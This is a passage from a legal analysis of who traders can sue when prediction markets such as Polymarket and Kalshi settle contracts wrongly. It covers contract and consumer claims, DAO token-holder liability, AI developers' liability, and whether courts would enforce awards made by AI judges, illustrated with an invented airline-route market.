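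Polymarket had not publicly answered the lawsuit when The Defiant reported it, and there seems to be no ruling yet. Polymarket's clarification suggests it would argue that a contract needs a cutoff for evidence as well as for the event, because otherwise a sale disclosed a year later could upset a settled market. But the rule that Cross quotes set a deadline only for the sale. Traders also point out that Polymarket left the market open after May 31. If a sale had to be public by the deadline, No had already won at midnight and there was no reason to keep the market open. Most careful readers with no money at stake would probably have chosen Yes, which would make this a misresolution in the strict sense.

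### The Khamenei market

Kalshi opened a market called "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" on January 8, 2026. Under the rules summary on its page, the March contract would resolve to Yes if Khamenei, Iran's leader, left office before March 1. On February 28, US and Israeli strikes killed him. Kalshi paused trading just before 3 p.m. Eastern time and closed the market that night. Yes holders did not receive $1 because Kalshi applied a clause for a leader who leaves "solely because they have died", under which the exchange pays both sides according to the last traded price before the death.

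Adam Risch and Yonatan Gliksman sued in federal court in California on March 5, on behalf of everyone who held Yes when trading stopped. Novian & Novian's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), written by the traders' lawyers, states that Risch bought 1,365 Yes shares for about $160 and Gliksman bought 1,451 for about $100. Full payment would have brought them $2,816 in total. At a last price of 6 cents, Gliksman's shares would have brought $87. Few people would hire a lawyer over sums this small, so a case like this depends on traders being able to sue as a class. The whole market had about $54 million in trading volume.

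The traders make seven claims:

- breach of contract, including the duty of good faith
- fraud
- negligent misrepresentation
- breach of California's Unfair Competition Law
- breach of its Consumers Legal Remedies Act
- unjust enrichment
- receiving property obtained by false pretences, which allows triple damages

The plaintiffs allege that the page summary left out the death clause, that Kalshi added a prominent warning only after the strikes began, and that it promoted the market and accepted trades while news of the death was spreading. They also allege that Kalshi never explained which trade it counted as the last one before the death.

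In an email to users that day, Kalshi maintained that the rules were clear but conceded that "many users did not have a full understanding" of them. It refunded fees and some losses. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, promised to display death clauses more prominently, and the company maintained that it does not offer markets that settle on death. Kalshi could also argue that the traders' reading would have made the contract unlawful, because the CFTC's rules at the time banned contracts on war and assassination. Kalshi does not seem to have published a formal reply to the lawsuit, and no court seems to have ruled on it.

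### Which words are the contract?

For the contract claims, the court must first decide which text bound the parties, because Kalshi's market page and its formal terms can differ. In August 2025, Kalshi displayed the San Francisco Unified School District as the source for a market on points scored by the 49ers, a football team. Shepstone reports that Kalshi called this a display issue and that the contract filed with the CFTC was correct. On that view, the filed terms prevail, including the death clause.

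US courts usually hold users to online terms if the site gave reasonable notice and the user clearly agreed, as most people do when they open an account. The date of the clause may therefore matter more than its prominence. If the clause was in the filed terms from January 8, the contract claim is hard to win, and the claims about misleading presentation become more important. The traders suspect that Kalshi may have added the clause later, which would mean Kalshi changed a contract while they held it.

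English courts have decided two similar disputes, with opposite results. In *Green v Petfre* (2021), an online blackjack player won about £1.7 million and the bookmaker Betfred refused to pay, blaming a software fault. The High Court ordered payment because the terms did not clearly cover the fault and Betfred had not properly brought them to the player's attention. In *Parker-Grennan v Camelot* (2024), a lottery player's screen showed a £1 million win as well as a £10 win. The Court of Appeal awarded only £10, because she had accepted terms that made the operator's official record decisive.

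The Strategy traders face a different problem, since Polymarket announced its reading after many of them had bought. Polymarket may clarify a question but not change its fundamental intent, so they must show that the clarification changed that intent. Moving the test from the sale to its announcement looks like such a change. US courts also tend to read unclear wording against the party that wrote it. Traders who bought after the clarification have a much weaker claim, because the new text was already on the page.

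One trader in that market held about 49,695 Yes shares, bought for roughly $35,000. Contract damages are meant to give the trader what the contract promised, here about $49,695. Damages for deception are more often meant to return the trader to their position before the purchase, here roughly $35,000. Polymarket would have to pay either sum from its own funds.

### When the platform has discretion

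A contract that gives one side discretion carries an implied duty to use it in good faith. New York's highest court applied this duty in *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995). A student's score on the SAT, a university entrance test, had risen by 410 points, and the testing company suspected that someone else had taken the exam. It withheld the score without properly considering evidence that the student had been there. The court held that this broke the contract because the company could not use its discretion arbitrarily or irrationally.

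A trader could cite the ruling against a platform that dismisses their evidence with a form letter. The court ordered the company to consider the evidence but did not order it to release the score, so a trader who won might likewise get only a fresh decision from the same platform, and could lose again.

The duty of good faith cannot override a clear term. If the death clause was part of the contract, Kalshi did not act in bad faith merely by applying it. The duty is more relevant to how Kalshi chose the last traded price, because the clause left room for judgement there and a difference of a few minutes could change every payment. In the Strategy case, it is relevant to why Polymarket clarified the rule only after the price of Yes had jumped.

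### Consumer protection law

Consumer statutes let a trader bring a claim over what a platform displayed, even if the formal terms favored the platform. Risch and Gliksman have a stronger case under these statutes than in contract. A summary that promises payment if a leader "leaves office" could mislead a reasonable person when the leader was 86 (85, by the traders' account) and the country was expecting war, even if a full and accurate version existed elsewhere. Kalshi's email helps them, though US evidence rules may stop them from using Mansour's promise of better warnings to prove that the earlier ones were inadequate.

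The remedies are less generous. California's Unfair Competition Law provides restitution, not damages, and a prediction market passes the losers' money to the winners. Kalshi kept mainly fees, which it refunded. The traders' complaint also names Kalshi Trading, an affiliate that buys and sells on the platform, but does not allege which side it held. If it held No shares, part of the money stayed within the group. Kalshi may argue that the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which covers goods and services, does not apply to a financial contract. Under the provision on false pretences, the traders would have to prove intent.

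New York's statutes against deceptive practices and false advertising allow damages, but they cap the extra damages for wilful conduct at $1,000 and $10,000 respectively. The deceptive transaction must also have taken place in New York. Polymarket could argue that transactions on its offshore venue don't meet this requirement, although one of the defendants, Blockratize, is a US company.

Finality clauses themselves are easier to challenge under European law. The EU's directive on unfair contract terms lists terms that may be unfair to consumers, including those that give a business the exclusive right to interpret the contract. An EU trader could cite the directive to challenge a clarification power like Polymarket's without first proving that anyone was misled.

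### Section 22(b) and bad faith

Congress added a separate right to sue exchanges to the Commodity Exchange Act in 1983. Under section 22(b), a licensed exchange is liable if it fails to enforce a rule it must enforce, or breaks the Act while enforcing one. The trader must sue in federal court within two years and prove that the exchange acted in bad faith and that this caused an actual loss on a transaction there. The section covers Kalshi and Polymarket's US exchange but not Polymarket's offshore venue.

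The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, explained bad faith in *Sam Wong & Son v. New York Mercantile Exchange* (1984), a case about a default on potato futures. A trader can show bad faith by showing either that the exchange's action had no basis in reason, or that self-interest or another improper motive was the main reason for it, even if the action was defensible. Negligence is not enough. Courts also expect a complaint to state facts that point to the motive, which a trader rarely has before the exchange hands over its records.

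An ordinary wrong settlement does not fit this test well. An exchange whose staff misread a league table has made an honest mistake, and a bad motive is hard to allege because the exchange usually has no stake in the outcome. Refusing to correct the mistake after someone has pointed it out is better evidence, because the exchange then knows the facts. Evidence that an affiliate profited, or that someone on the deciding committee held shares, would be stronger still.

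Section 22(b) requires an actual loss, which is another obstacle. Yes holders in the Khamenei market who got back what they paid lost the chance of a large gain, and an exchange could argue that this is not an actual loss. Risch and Gliksman brought all seven of their claims under state law instead of section 22(b), so they do not need to prove bad faith in the federal sense.

Kalshi may reply that federal law overrides those claims. It is arguing this against Mark Moran, a former US Senate candidate who sued over a five-year suspension and a $6,229 penalty for trading on his own campaign. Curcio (2026) reports in *Kalshi Seeks Dismissal of $15 Million Lawsuit Over Election Bets* that Moran is suing under section 22(b) and for breach of contract. Kalshi argues that he should first have asked the CFTC to review the penalty, and that the Commodity Exchange Act overrides the contract claim.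 The judge is due to hear Kalshi's motion to dismiss on December 23.

The first argument would do little to defeat a settlement complaint, because that review covers discipline and access to the exchange. A 1992 decision by the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, supports the second. Farmers had sued the Chicago Board of Trade over an emergency order that forced traders to reduce their soybean positions. The court held that state law could not be used where it would directly affect trading on a futures market or how the market operated. Traders can answer that section 22(b) is worded as the exclusive remedy under the Act, so it does not affect remedies under other laws. They can also argue that holding an exchange to its own contract does not impose a state's policy on it.

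The appeals courts' disagreement over sports betting does not settle this question, because those courts were deciding whether states may regulate sports contracts. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Litigation Tracker* records that the Sixth Circuit in September and the Fourth Circuit in November also ruled against Kalshi's requests for protection from state gambling law. The Khamenei contract was not about sport, and a trader's claim for payment is not a gambling prosecution. If Kalshi's argument nevertheless succeeds, a wrongly paid customer of a licensed exchange will have to prove bad faith to recover anything.

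### If an AI judge had decided

An AI judge would probably not have prevented either lawsuit. A careful model given Polymarket's clarification would have answered No in the Strategy market, and one given the death clause would have applied the last traded price. Both disputes are about the text the platform chose to give the decider.

If a model misreads the evidence, a trader's contract claim depends on how the platform describes the model's role. If the contract pays when an event happens and the platform uses a model to determine whether it did, a wrong answer breaches the contract just as a mistake by the platform's staff would. If the contract pays according to the model's answer, as on Gensyn's Delphi, the platform can argue that it paid what it promised. The trader must then argue that the model ran on the wrong prompt or sources, or that the terms misdescribed the bet.

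Automated adjudication gives the trader some help in arguing that the platform breached its duty of good faith. A stored prompt, the search results and the model's answer show what the decider considered, which staff emails may not. Under the *Dalton* approach, a platform that relied on the model's answer and refused to look at a trader's contrary evidence would be in a poor position. The trader could challenge that refusal, which is a human decision, without having to show that the model was irrational.

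Consumer law would apply most directly to the platform's advertising. If a platform advertises its AI judge as accurate or neutral but its own tests show frequent errors on the kind of market it sells, a court can compare the claim with the test results. A trader has no comparable figure for the accuracy of a human committee.

An AI judge would hurt the trader most under Section 22(b). A model has no shares and no motive that a court could recognise, and it usually produces a plausible reason for a wrong answer, so a single error would look honest. The trader would have to show bad faith by the people using the model. Someone might have rerun it until it gave a convenient answer, or kept using it after repeated errors of the same kind, and the logs could prove either. Without logs, the claim would be harder to prove, although a court might hold their absence against an exchange that had a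 duty to preserve them.

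## Can token voters, software authors or AI developers be held liable?

A trader who cannot recover losses from the platform may sue the token holders who voted, the programmers who wrote the smart contract, the company that supplied the data, or the developer of the AI model. The trader usually has no contract with any of them and must show that they owed a legal duty anyway. US courts have been fairly willing to treat token holders as partners who are liable for one another's business conduct, but much less willing to hold software authors or information suppliers liable for a stranger's financial loss.

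### Token holders as partners

A DAO often has no registered legal form, and some founders seem to choose it partly for that reason. In August 2021 the company behind bZx, a protocol for leveraged cryptocurrency trading, handed control to the holders of its token. The CFTC alleged that the founders expected this to put bZx beyond the reach of US regulators. In 2022 the agency sued the DAO, by then called Ooki. A federal judge in San Francisco let it deliver the lawsuit through the help chat and forum on Ooki's website.

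In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the judge accepted that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group that acts for a common purpose and that others can sue. He entered a default judgment with a penalty of about $643,000. Because nobody appeared in Ooki's defence, he had to take the CFTC's factual allegations as true, which makes the ruling a weaker precedent. The ruling did not make any individual member pay, as Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* points out. It also did not settle who the members were. The CFTC counted everyone who had voted, but the law firm Kramer Levin notes in *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* that the court hinted at a wider group that might include people who merely held tokens.

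Private plaintiffs have used a harsher theory, that token holders are general partners. Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, even if they never meant to. Each partner is liable for all the partnership's debts, so someone with a $100,000 judgment could collect the whole sum from a holder of 2% of the tokens, who would then have to seek the others' shares from them. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), bZx users who had lost cryptocurrency to a hacker sued token holders for negligence on this basis, and a federal court in San Diego let the claim go ahead.

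Judge Vince Chhabria (2024) examined the question in more detail in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*. Lido pools customers' ether, earns rewards on it and keeps a share. Andrew Samuels lost money on Lido's token and sued four investment firms that held it, arguing that they were partners in a business that had sold unregistered securities. A company that appeared on Lido's side argued that Lido was only software. Chhabria replied that software does not hold votes, keep a treasury or hire more than 70 employees. He kept three firms in the case, including Andreessen Horowitz, whose crypto arm backs Gensyn, because the complaint described them as active in Lido's governance. He dismissed the fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint alleged little beyond its purchase of tokens.

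The law professor Eric Goldman objects in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* that this line is hard to draw when every token carries a vote. Chhabria expected the evidence to show whether the partnership was narrower or wider. The case seems to have had no later ruling, and no US court seems to have made an individual holder pay a DAO's debt. Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming have passed laws that limit liability for DAOs, according to Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners*, but a DAO must qualify under one of them to benefit.

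### What this could mean for UMA's voters

UMA's large holders resemble the Lido investors in some ways. They earn a return for staking, and they vote on changes to the system as well as on answers. For example, they approved the oracle that Polymarket manages. They could argue that answering questions for a reward does not make them co-owners of a business. California courts treat profit-sharing as evidence of a partnership but do not require it, which weakens that argument. A holder of a few tokens who never votes faces the least risk of liability.

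Partnership only makes members share a debt, however, and a trader must first show that the partnership did something wrong. Ooki had run an unlicensed exchange, Lido had allegedly sold unregistered securities, and the bZx users blamed the DAO for protecting their deposits poorly. None of these rulings treats a mistaken vote as a legal wrong. If most of UMA's voters honestly misread a contract, as some may have done in the Ukraine minerals market, a trader would have to sue them for careless judgement, which is the hardest kind of claim to win.

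A token voter is more exposed to liability if they buy nearly worthless shares and knowingly vote for a false answer to make those shares pay out. A losing trader could sue for fraud or for deliberate interference with a contract, and courts are much more willing to compensate purely financial losses when the wrong was intentional. The Commodity Exchange Act also lets traders sue over manipulation, though a trader on Polymarket's offshore venue would have to show enough connection with the United States.

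Such a claim still faces three difficulties:

- The trader has to prove that the voter did not believe the answer. Many voters with positions may sincerely think they are right, and buying shares early is consistent with that. Buying them for 2 cents after the result was plain is much better evidence.
- The vote has to have mattered. Even the largest holder may be unable to decide a question alone, as in the minerals market, so a court would have to accept that a large contribution is enough or find that several holders acted together.
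- The voter can argue that Polymarket promised to pay according to the oracle's answer, so the contract was performed exactly and nobody interfered with it. The trader would reply that the contract assumed an honest vote.

Even where blockchain records link a vote to a Polymarket account, the trader can collect only after identifying the person behind the account, and only if that person has assets.

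### Authors of smart contracts

The leading case on the liability of software authors is *Risley v. Uniswap*. Uniswap is a set of smart contracts through which anyone can trade tokens. Investors who had bought worthless "scam tokens" could not identify the issuers, so they sued Uniswap's developer, its founder, Hayden Adams, and investors in the company. In August 2023 Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the federal securities claims, writing that it "defies logic" to hold the drafter of a smart contract liable for a stranger's misuse of it. According to Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026), she compared the suit to suing the payment app Venmo over a drug deal.

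An appeals court upheld that part of the ruling in February 2025, and the investors returned with claims under state law. They alleged that more than 98% of the tokens traded through Uniswap's interface were scams and that the company had collected over $100 million in fees from fraudulent trading (CryptoSlate, 2026). On March 2, 2026, Failla permanently dismissed those claims, rejecting the theories that Uniswap had aided the fraud or broken consumer protection law (The Block, *Uniswap wins full dismissal in long-running scam token class action*, 2026). One reason was that the complaint did not sufficiently connect what Uniswap and Adams had done to the investors' losses (Bloomberg Law, *Uniswap Labs Crypto Exchange Spared From 'Scam Token' Lawsuit*, 2026).

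*Risley* strongly protects a programmer whose smart contract pays out on someone else's false answer, because the code worked as designed. It is less relevant to a programmer whose own mistake sends the money to the wrong side. That programmer would probably rely on the open-source licence, which typically offers the code "as is" and disclaims liability. If a platform hired the programmer, the platform may have a claim under their contract that its customers do not have.

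Control also matters. The company that first ran bZx held administrator keys that let it pause trading and move customers' funds, so it operated the software as well as writing it. An administrator who can resolve a Polymarket market directly is in a similar position and would find it hard to argue that the code alone decided the outcome.

### Why negligence law rarely covers lost money

In most US states, someone who carelessly causes a stranger only financial loss does not have to pay for it. Lawyers call this the economic loss rule. If a careless driver hits a van, the driver pays for the van and the injuries, but not for the profits lost by a shop expecting a delivery. California's Supreme Court applied the rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). Local businesses had lost customers after a long gas leak drove residents away, but they recovered nothing because they had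 suffered no injury or property damage. Courts mainly fear unlimited claims, because one mistake can cost an unknown number of people money.

Information that sets the amount of a payment can be an exception. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a seller of beans hired public weighers to certify the weight of 905 bags, and the buyer paid by the certificate. The weighers had overstated the weight, and New York's highest court made them reimburse the buyer for the overpayment, although the buyer had not hired them. They knew the buyer would rely on the certificate to pay for the beans. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the same court refused to make accountants liable in negligence to a lender who had relied on their client's balance sheet, because the accountants could not know who might use it.

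An oracle's proposer is more like the weighers than the accountants, because it answers one question about one market and knows that the answer will decide who receives the money. The comparison is imperfect, since traders come and go and the proposer doesn't know them, but the market's size limits the loss. A news organisation is closer to the accountants. In *Jaillet v. Cashman* (1923), New York's courts rejected a claim by a trader who had lost money after the Dow Jones ticker misreported a Supreme Court decision. A league or newspaper that a contract names as its source, perhaps without asking, would have the same defence. A price-feed company that sells data specifically for settling contracts falls between the two, and a claim against it would be the one most worth testing in court.

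California courts also recognise a duty where there is a "special relationship". They consider how far the defendant's work was intended to affect the plaintiff, how foreseeable and certain the harm was, how closely the conduct was connected to it, how blameworthy the defendant was, and whether liability would prevent future harm. The *Sarcuni* court considered this test before it let the bZx users' negligence claim continue.

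In *Spandeck Engineering v Defence Science & Technology Agency* (2007), Singapore's Court of Appeal adopted one test for all negligence claims, including those for financial loss. The case resembled a settlement dispute because a builder complained that the agency supervising a government project had certified too little work for payment. The court found that the agency owed the builder no duty of care, partly because the building contract let the builder take the government to arbitration. A trader on a venue with no appeal could argue that this reason does not apply.

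### AI developers and the companies that use their models

An AI developer is further from the trader than any of these. It sells a general model to many customers and usually does not know that one of them is using it to settle bets. Its terms limit what even the customer can claim. OpenAI's consumer terms from late 2024, for instance, offer the service "as is", warn that answers may be wrong, and cap liability at $100 or the customer's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Those terms do not bind a trader who never agreed to them, but the developer can cite the warning to argue that nobody should have moved money based on an unchecked answer.

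Some companies pass the risk to their clients. JPMorgan, for example, leaves clients to bear losses from its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French report on AI agents.

The best-known ruling on money lost through an AI's mistake holds the company that deployed it responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares for travel to a relative's funeral. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

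Moffatt's loss was purely financial, but Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. It would not have owed a stranger that duty. A trader could use the same reasoning against a platform that presents its AI judge's answer as the outcome. The decision does not help a trader sue the model's developer, and it does not bind other courts.

Claims against developers have gone further where someone died. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that the app could count as a product for product liability claims. The economic loss rule, which limits tort claims for purely financial losses, doesn't block a claim over a death, so the ruling offers little to someone who lost money on a bet.

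### The new EU rules leave out lost money

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict liability, which does not depend on fault, to software. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers AI systems, whether they run on the buyer's device or in the cloud. AI developers count as manufacturers and cannot exclude this liability by contract.

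A wrongly settled bet is still outside the directive. Compensation covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that is not for professional use. Even if shares on a blockchain count as data, a wrong resolution does not corrupt them, because they remain in the trader's wallet and only lose their value. According to the preamble, pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a wrong answer about a football match is not unsafe in that sense. The directive also excludes open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

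The directive leaves national law in place, so the answer can depend on the country. In principle, French law requires anyone whose fault causes damage, including financial damage, to pay for it. German law generally does not require compensation for careless financial harm between strangers, but it does for deliberate harm that offends good morals, which could include a corrupt vote.

The AI liability directive, a separate proposal that the European Commission made in September 2022, would have made it easier for claimants to prove their case. Courts could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output, unless the defendant showed otherwise, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. Two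 months later, the Parliament's legal affairs committee declined to challenge the withdrawal in court (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*).

In October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for a new AI liability law, and the centre-right replied that the EU's existing AI Act was enough (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Even the withdrawn proposal would have left it to national law to decide whether a careless AI developer owes a trader anything.

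### One wrong payment of $100,000

Suppose someone opens a market on a venue like Delphi, where the creator writes the settlement prompt. Traders bet on whether Norvia, an invented airline, will launch flights to Lima by June 30. The creator defines a launch in the market's description as the first commercial flight, but in the prompt tells the model only to check whether Norvia "launched its Lima route" in time. On June 20 Norvia starts selling tickets, and newspapers report that it has launched the route. The first plane leaves on July 8. The model answers Yes, the creator confirms the answer, and the smart contract pays $100,000 to the wrong side. Ana, one of the losing traders, had paid $8,000 for 20,000 No shares that should have paid out $20,000.

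| Defendant | Ground | Prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Market creator | Negligence, or fraud if the creator knew the answer was wrong | Fair, if Ana can find the creator |
| Platform | Breach of contract or consumer law | Depends on whether it promised the true outcome or the model's answer |
| AI developer | Negligence | Very poor |
| Newspapers | Negligence | Very poor |
| Author of the smart contract | Negligence | Very poor, as the code worked |

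The market's creator most resembles the bean weighers. The creator wrote the prompt specifically for this market, earned fees from it and could foresee that loose wording would send the money to the wrong people. The creator would argue that Ana could have read the prompt before she bought, and a court might reduce her award for that reason. If the court treated the prompt as a negligent misstatement, it might also limit the award to the $8,000 she paid. Ana's negligence claim is doubtful, but she would have a much stronger claim for fraud if evidence showed that the creator held Yes shares, or ran the model several times and submitted the answer that suited the creator.

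The developer can point out that the model answered the question it was given. The newspapers used "launched" the way airlines do, and never agreed to settle a bet. Ana could also sue the traders who collected the money, but she would be seeking the return of a mistaken payment, not compensation for a wrong.

On Polymarket, UMA's voters might have made the same mistake. Ana would have little hope of a successful claim against an honest majority, but she would have a reasonable claim against a voter who bought Yes shares for 2 cents each in July and then voted Yes.

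Ana's position would be worse if the creator had copied the full definition into the prompt and the model had still answered Yes. The creator would then have done most of what a careful person could, except check the answer before confirming it. The fault would lie mainly in the model, whose developer owes Ana no clear duty. Unless the platform had promised to settle according to the true outcome, she might have nobody to sue with much chance of success.

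## Will courts enforce a wrong award, or one made by an AI?

A human arbitrator could have misread Ana's contract as badly as the AI judge did, and she would probably have had no remedy then either. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private person make a final decision on their dispute. If the loser does not pay, the winner can ask a court to confirm the decision, known as an award, and then collect on it like a court judgment. US courts confirm awards that contain obvious mistakes, and they rarely let the loser sue the arbitrator. No US court seems to have decided whether an AI can have the same legal status as a human arbitrator.

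### What a court can correct

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 governs most commercial arbitration in the United States. Section 10 allows a court to order vacatur, the cancelling of an award, on four grounds:

- Someone obtained the award by corruption, fraud or undue means.
- An arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt.
- The arbitrators committed misconduct that harmed a party's rights, such as refusing to hear important evidence.
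- The arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they made no final and definite award.

A mistake of fact or law is not a ground for setting aside an award under the Federal Arbitration Act. Section 11 lets a court correct slips such as an evident miscalculation, so a court can fix damages that the arbitrator added up wrongly, but it can't reverse an award because the wrong party won. The loser has only three months to give notice of a challenge.

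In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and its tenant, the toy company Mattel, were arguing over who should pay to clean up a factory site in Oregon. Their arbitration agreement told the court to overturn any award with legal errors or findings that lacked substantial evidence. The Supreme Court held that a court acting under the Act could not do this, because the Act's listed grounds for overturning an award are the only ones. It reasoned that full review would turn arbitration into the first stage of a long lawsuit. The ruling left room for closer review under state law, and California's highest court allowed it later that year in *Cable Connection v. DIRECTV*. A platform could therefore give traders an appeal against mistakes by writing one into an arbitration agreement under California law.

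Without such a clause, courts enforce awards despite serious errors. The former baseball player Steve Garvey claimed $3 million from a fund for players harmed when team owners colluded over salaries. The arbitrator rejected the claim because he did not believe a letter in which the former president of Garvey's team admitted the collusion. An appeals court thought this irrational and ordered an award for Garvey, but in 2001 the Supreme Court reversed it, holding that even a serious factual error is no reason to refuse enforcement. This was a labour case, but courts defer to commercial arbitrators in much the same way.

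Suppose an arbitrator had decided that Norvia "launched" its route when it began selling tickets. Under *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), a court would ask only whether the arbitrator had interpreted the contract at all, not whether the interpretation was right. Ana would lose. She would have a case only if the arbitrator had ignored the contract and decided by a personal idea of fairness, which would exceed the arbitrator's powers.

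### Why the loser cannot sue the arbitrator

Judges are immune from claims for damages over their decisions, and US courts extend this immunity to arbitrators. In *Corey v. New York Stock Exchange* (1982), an investor who had lost an arbitration against his broker sued the exchange that had organised it. The Sixth Circuit dismissed the suit and held that the immunity protects the organisation as well as the arbitrators. Without this immunity, the loser could reargue the whole case by suing the arbitrator, and an arbitrator might favour whichever side seemed more likely to sue.

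In *Butz v. Economou* (1978), a case about officials who had tried to suspend a commodities firm's registration, the Supreme Court gave immunity to officials who judge such cases inside government agencies because their hearings share the main safeguards of a court. Each side presents evidence and answers the other's, the decider is independent of both, and the decision rests on a record that others can review. The immunity depends on this procedure, so having the final say is not enough to qualify for it.

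Arbitrators' immunity from suit covers only the act of deciding. In *Morgan Phillips v. JAMS/Endispute* (2006), a California appeals court let a company sue an arbitrator who had held a hearing and then withdrawn without making an award. English law protects arbitrators unless they act in bad faith, and Singapore's statute on international arbitration expressly protects them from liability for negligence and mistakes of law, fact or procedure.

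### Experts and manifest error

Contracts often send a narrower question, such as the value of some shares or the quality of a cargo, to an expert who investigates and answers it without a hearing. This is closer to what happens on a prediction market. In England, the expert's answer is contractually binding, and many contracts make it final "in the absence of manifest error". In *Veba Oil v. Petrotrade* (2001), the Court of Appeal defined a manifest error as a blunder so obvious that nobody could reasonably disagree about it.

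If an AI judge reported the wrong winner of a match, that would be a manifest error, because anyone can check the score. Its answer on whether Zelensky wore a suit would not be, because careful readers disagree. A manifest-error clause therefore separates misresolutions in the strict sense from disputes over wording, without giving every loser a second hearing.

In *Veba* itself, the contract told the inspector to measure a fuel's density by a particular method, but the inspector used a newer and more accurate one. The court held that the result did not bind the buyer, because the parties had agreed to accept an answer reached by the method they named. The same reasoning would apply to an AI judge that relied on a news site when the contract named the league's own results page, even if the news site was right.

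Experts also lack the arbitrator's immunity. In *Arenson v. Casson Beckman Rutley* (1975), a man had to sell his shares in a family company to his uncle at a price set by the company's auditors, about £4,900. A few months later the company went public, and the shares were worth about six times as much. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, let him sue the auditors for negligence. It held that a person who settles a figure is not immune unless the parties have submitted a dispute for a judicial decision.

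US courts sometimes treat an expert's decision as an arbitration. *Fit Tech v. Bally Total Fitness* (2004) concerned a sale of gyms in which part of the price depended on later earnings and accountants were to settle disagreements. The First Circuit found that the accountants' process was arbitration because it had an independent decider, standards to apply and a chance for each side to present its case. Kalshi's and UMA's decisions fit that description poorly. Kalshi's staff decide how to settle contracts that Kalshi wrote, and a trader who posts evidence in UMA's chat channels cannot be sure that any voter will read it.

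### The committees that decide on defaults

The closest human counterparts to a prediction market's decider are the committees that rule on credit default swaps. One side of a swap pays a regular fee, and the other pays out if a named borrower defaults. Since 2009, these committees, organised under the rules of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, have decided whether a default or similar "credit event" has occurred. A full committee has 15 voting members, ten from banks that deal in the swaps and five from investment firms. The committee needs 80% of the votes to decide that a credit event has occurred, and if the members cannot agree, outside experts decide.

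In March 2012 the committee for Europe decided that Greece's debt restructuring had not yet triggered payment on credit default swaps. Eight days later, after Greece had forced reluctant bondholders to take part, the committee decided that a credit event had occurred. That vote determined whether swaps on about $3.2 billion of Greek debt, net of offsetting positions, would pay out.

Firms on ISDA's committees may hold the swaps they vote on, which is also the main complaint about UMA's voters. But unlike UMA, ISDA publishes its committees' members and how each one voted, and sends deadlocks to people outside the market. Its standard terms release members from liability for their decisions, except for fraud or wilful misconduct. By agreeing to these terms, the banks and funds that trade the swaps give members much of the immunity that courts give arbitrators.

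In 2024 the law firm Linklaters reviewed the committees for ISDA and recommended adding independent members, publishing reasons for decisions and creating a separate body to oversee the rules. Professional traders had accepted the committees for 15 years but still wanted them to explain their decisions.

### Must an arbitrator be human?

Some start-ups already sell binding decisions made by AI without meaningful human review. *The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026), an article by a Boston lawyer, argues that courts cannot enforce such awards under the Federal Arbitration Act, even if both parties agreed to them.

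The argument starts from the meaning of "arbitrator" in 1925. The Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that a statute's meaning is fixed at enactment, so Evans consults dictionaries of the period. The 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* defined an arbitrator as "a private, disinterested person" whom the parties choose to give judgment between them, and *Webster's* of 1913 also required a person. Other sections of the Act fit this reading. For example, arbitrators may summon witnesses to "attend before them", wording that is hard to apply to a computer program.

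Evans's main evidence is Section 10, which lets courts vacate awards for corruption, partiality and misconduct. These are moral failings, and a program cannot take a bribe or hide a friendship with one of the parties. A court could therefore have no ground to vacate an award that rested on invented facts or on training data skewed against one kind of claimant. Evans calls this the "vacatur gap". The article's second part adds the constitutional concern that courts accept private arbitration partly because they can still review it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges use an algorithm's risk scores in sentencing only if they still made the decision.

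The dictionaries are good evidence, though the Supreme Court has qualified its rule about fixed meaning. In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), the source of the words Evans quotes from *Loper Bright*, the Court added that "new applications may arise in light of changes in the world". The question is whether being a person was part of the meaning of "arbitrator" in 1925 or was only true of every arbitrator at the time. The definitions support Evans because they use the word "person".

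The vacatur gap is narrower than Evans suggests. The fraud ground also covers fraud by a party or a witness. In *Bonar v. Dean Witter Reynolds* (1988), which Evans cites, the court set aside part of the award because an expert witness had lied about his qualifications, although the arbitrators were blameless. The same ground would cover a trader who fooled an AI judge with planted evidence. A program can also exceed its powers without intent, for example by deciding a question that nobody had asked. Courts do not correct a human arbitrator's factual errors either, as Garvey's case shows.

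Bias without a motive may not count as "evident partiality". Kota's models, for example, seemed to lean towards No when evidence was missing. On Evans's reading, a Yes holder could prove that lean and still fail to meet the standard.

Evans also reads Section 9 as requiring arbitrators to sign the award. The Act's signature rule is in Section 7 and applies to summonses to witnesses, so this point adds little.

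### The case from consent
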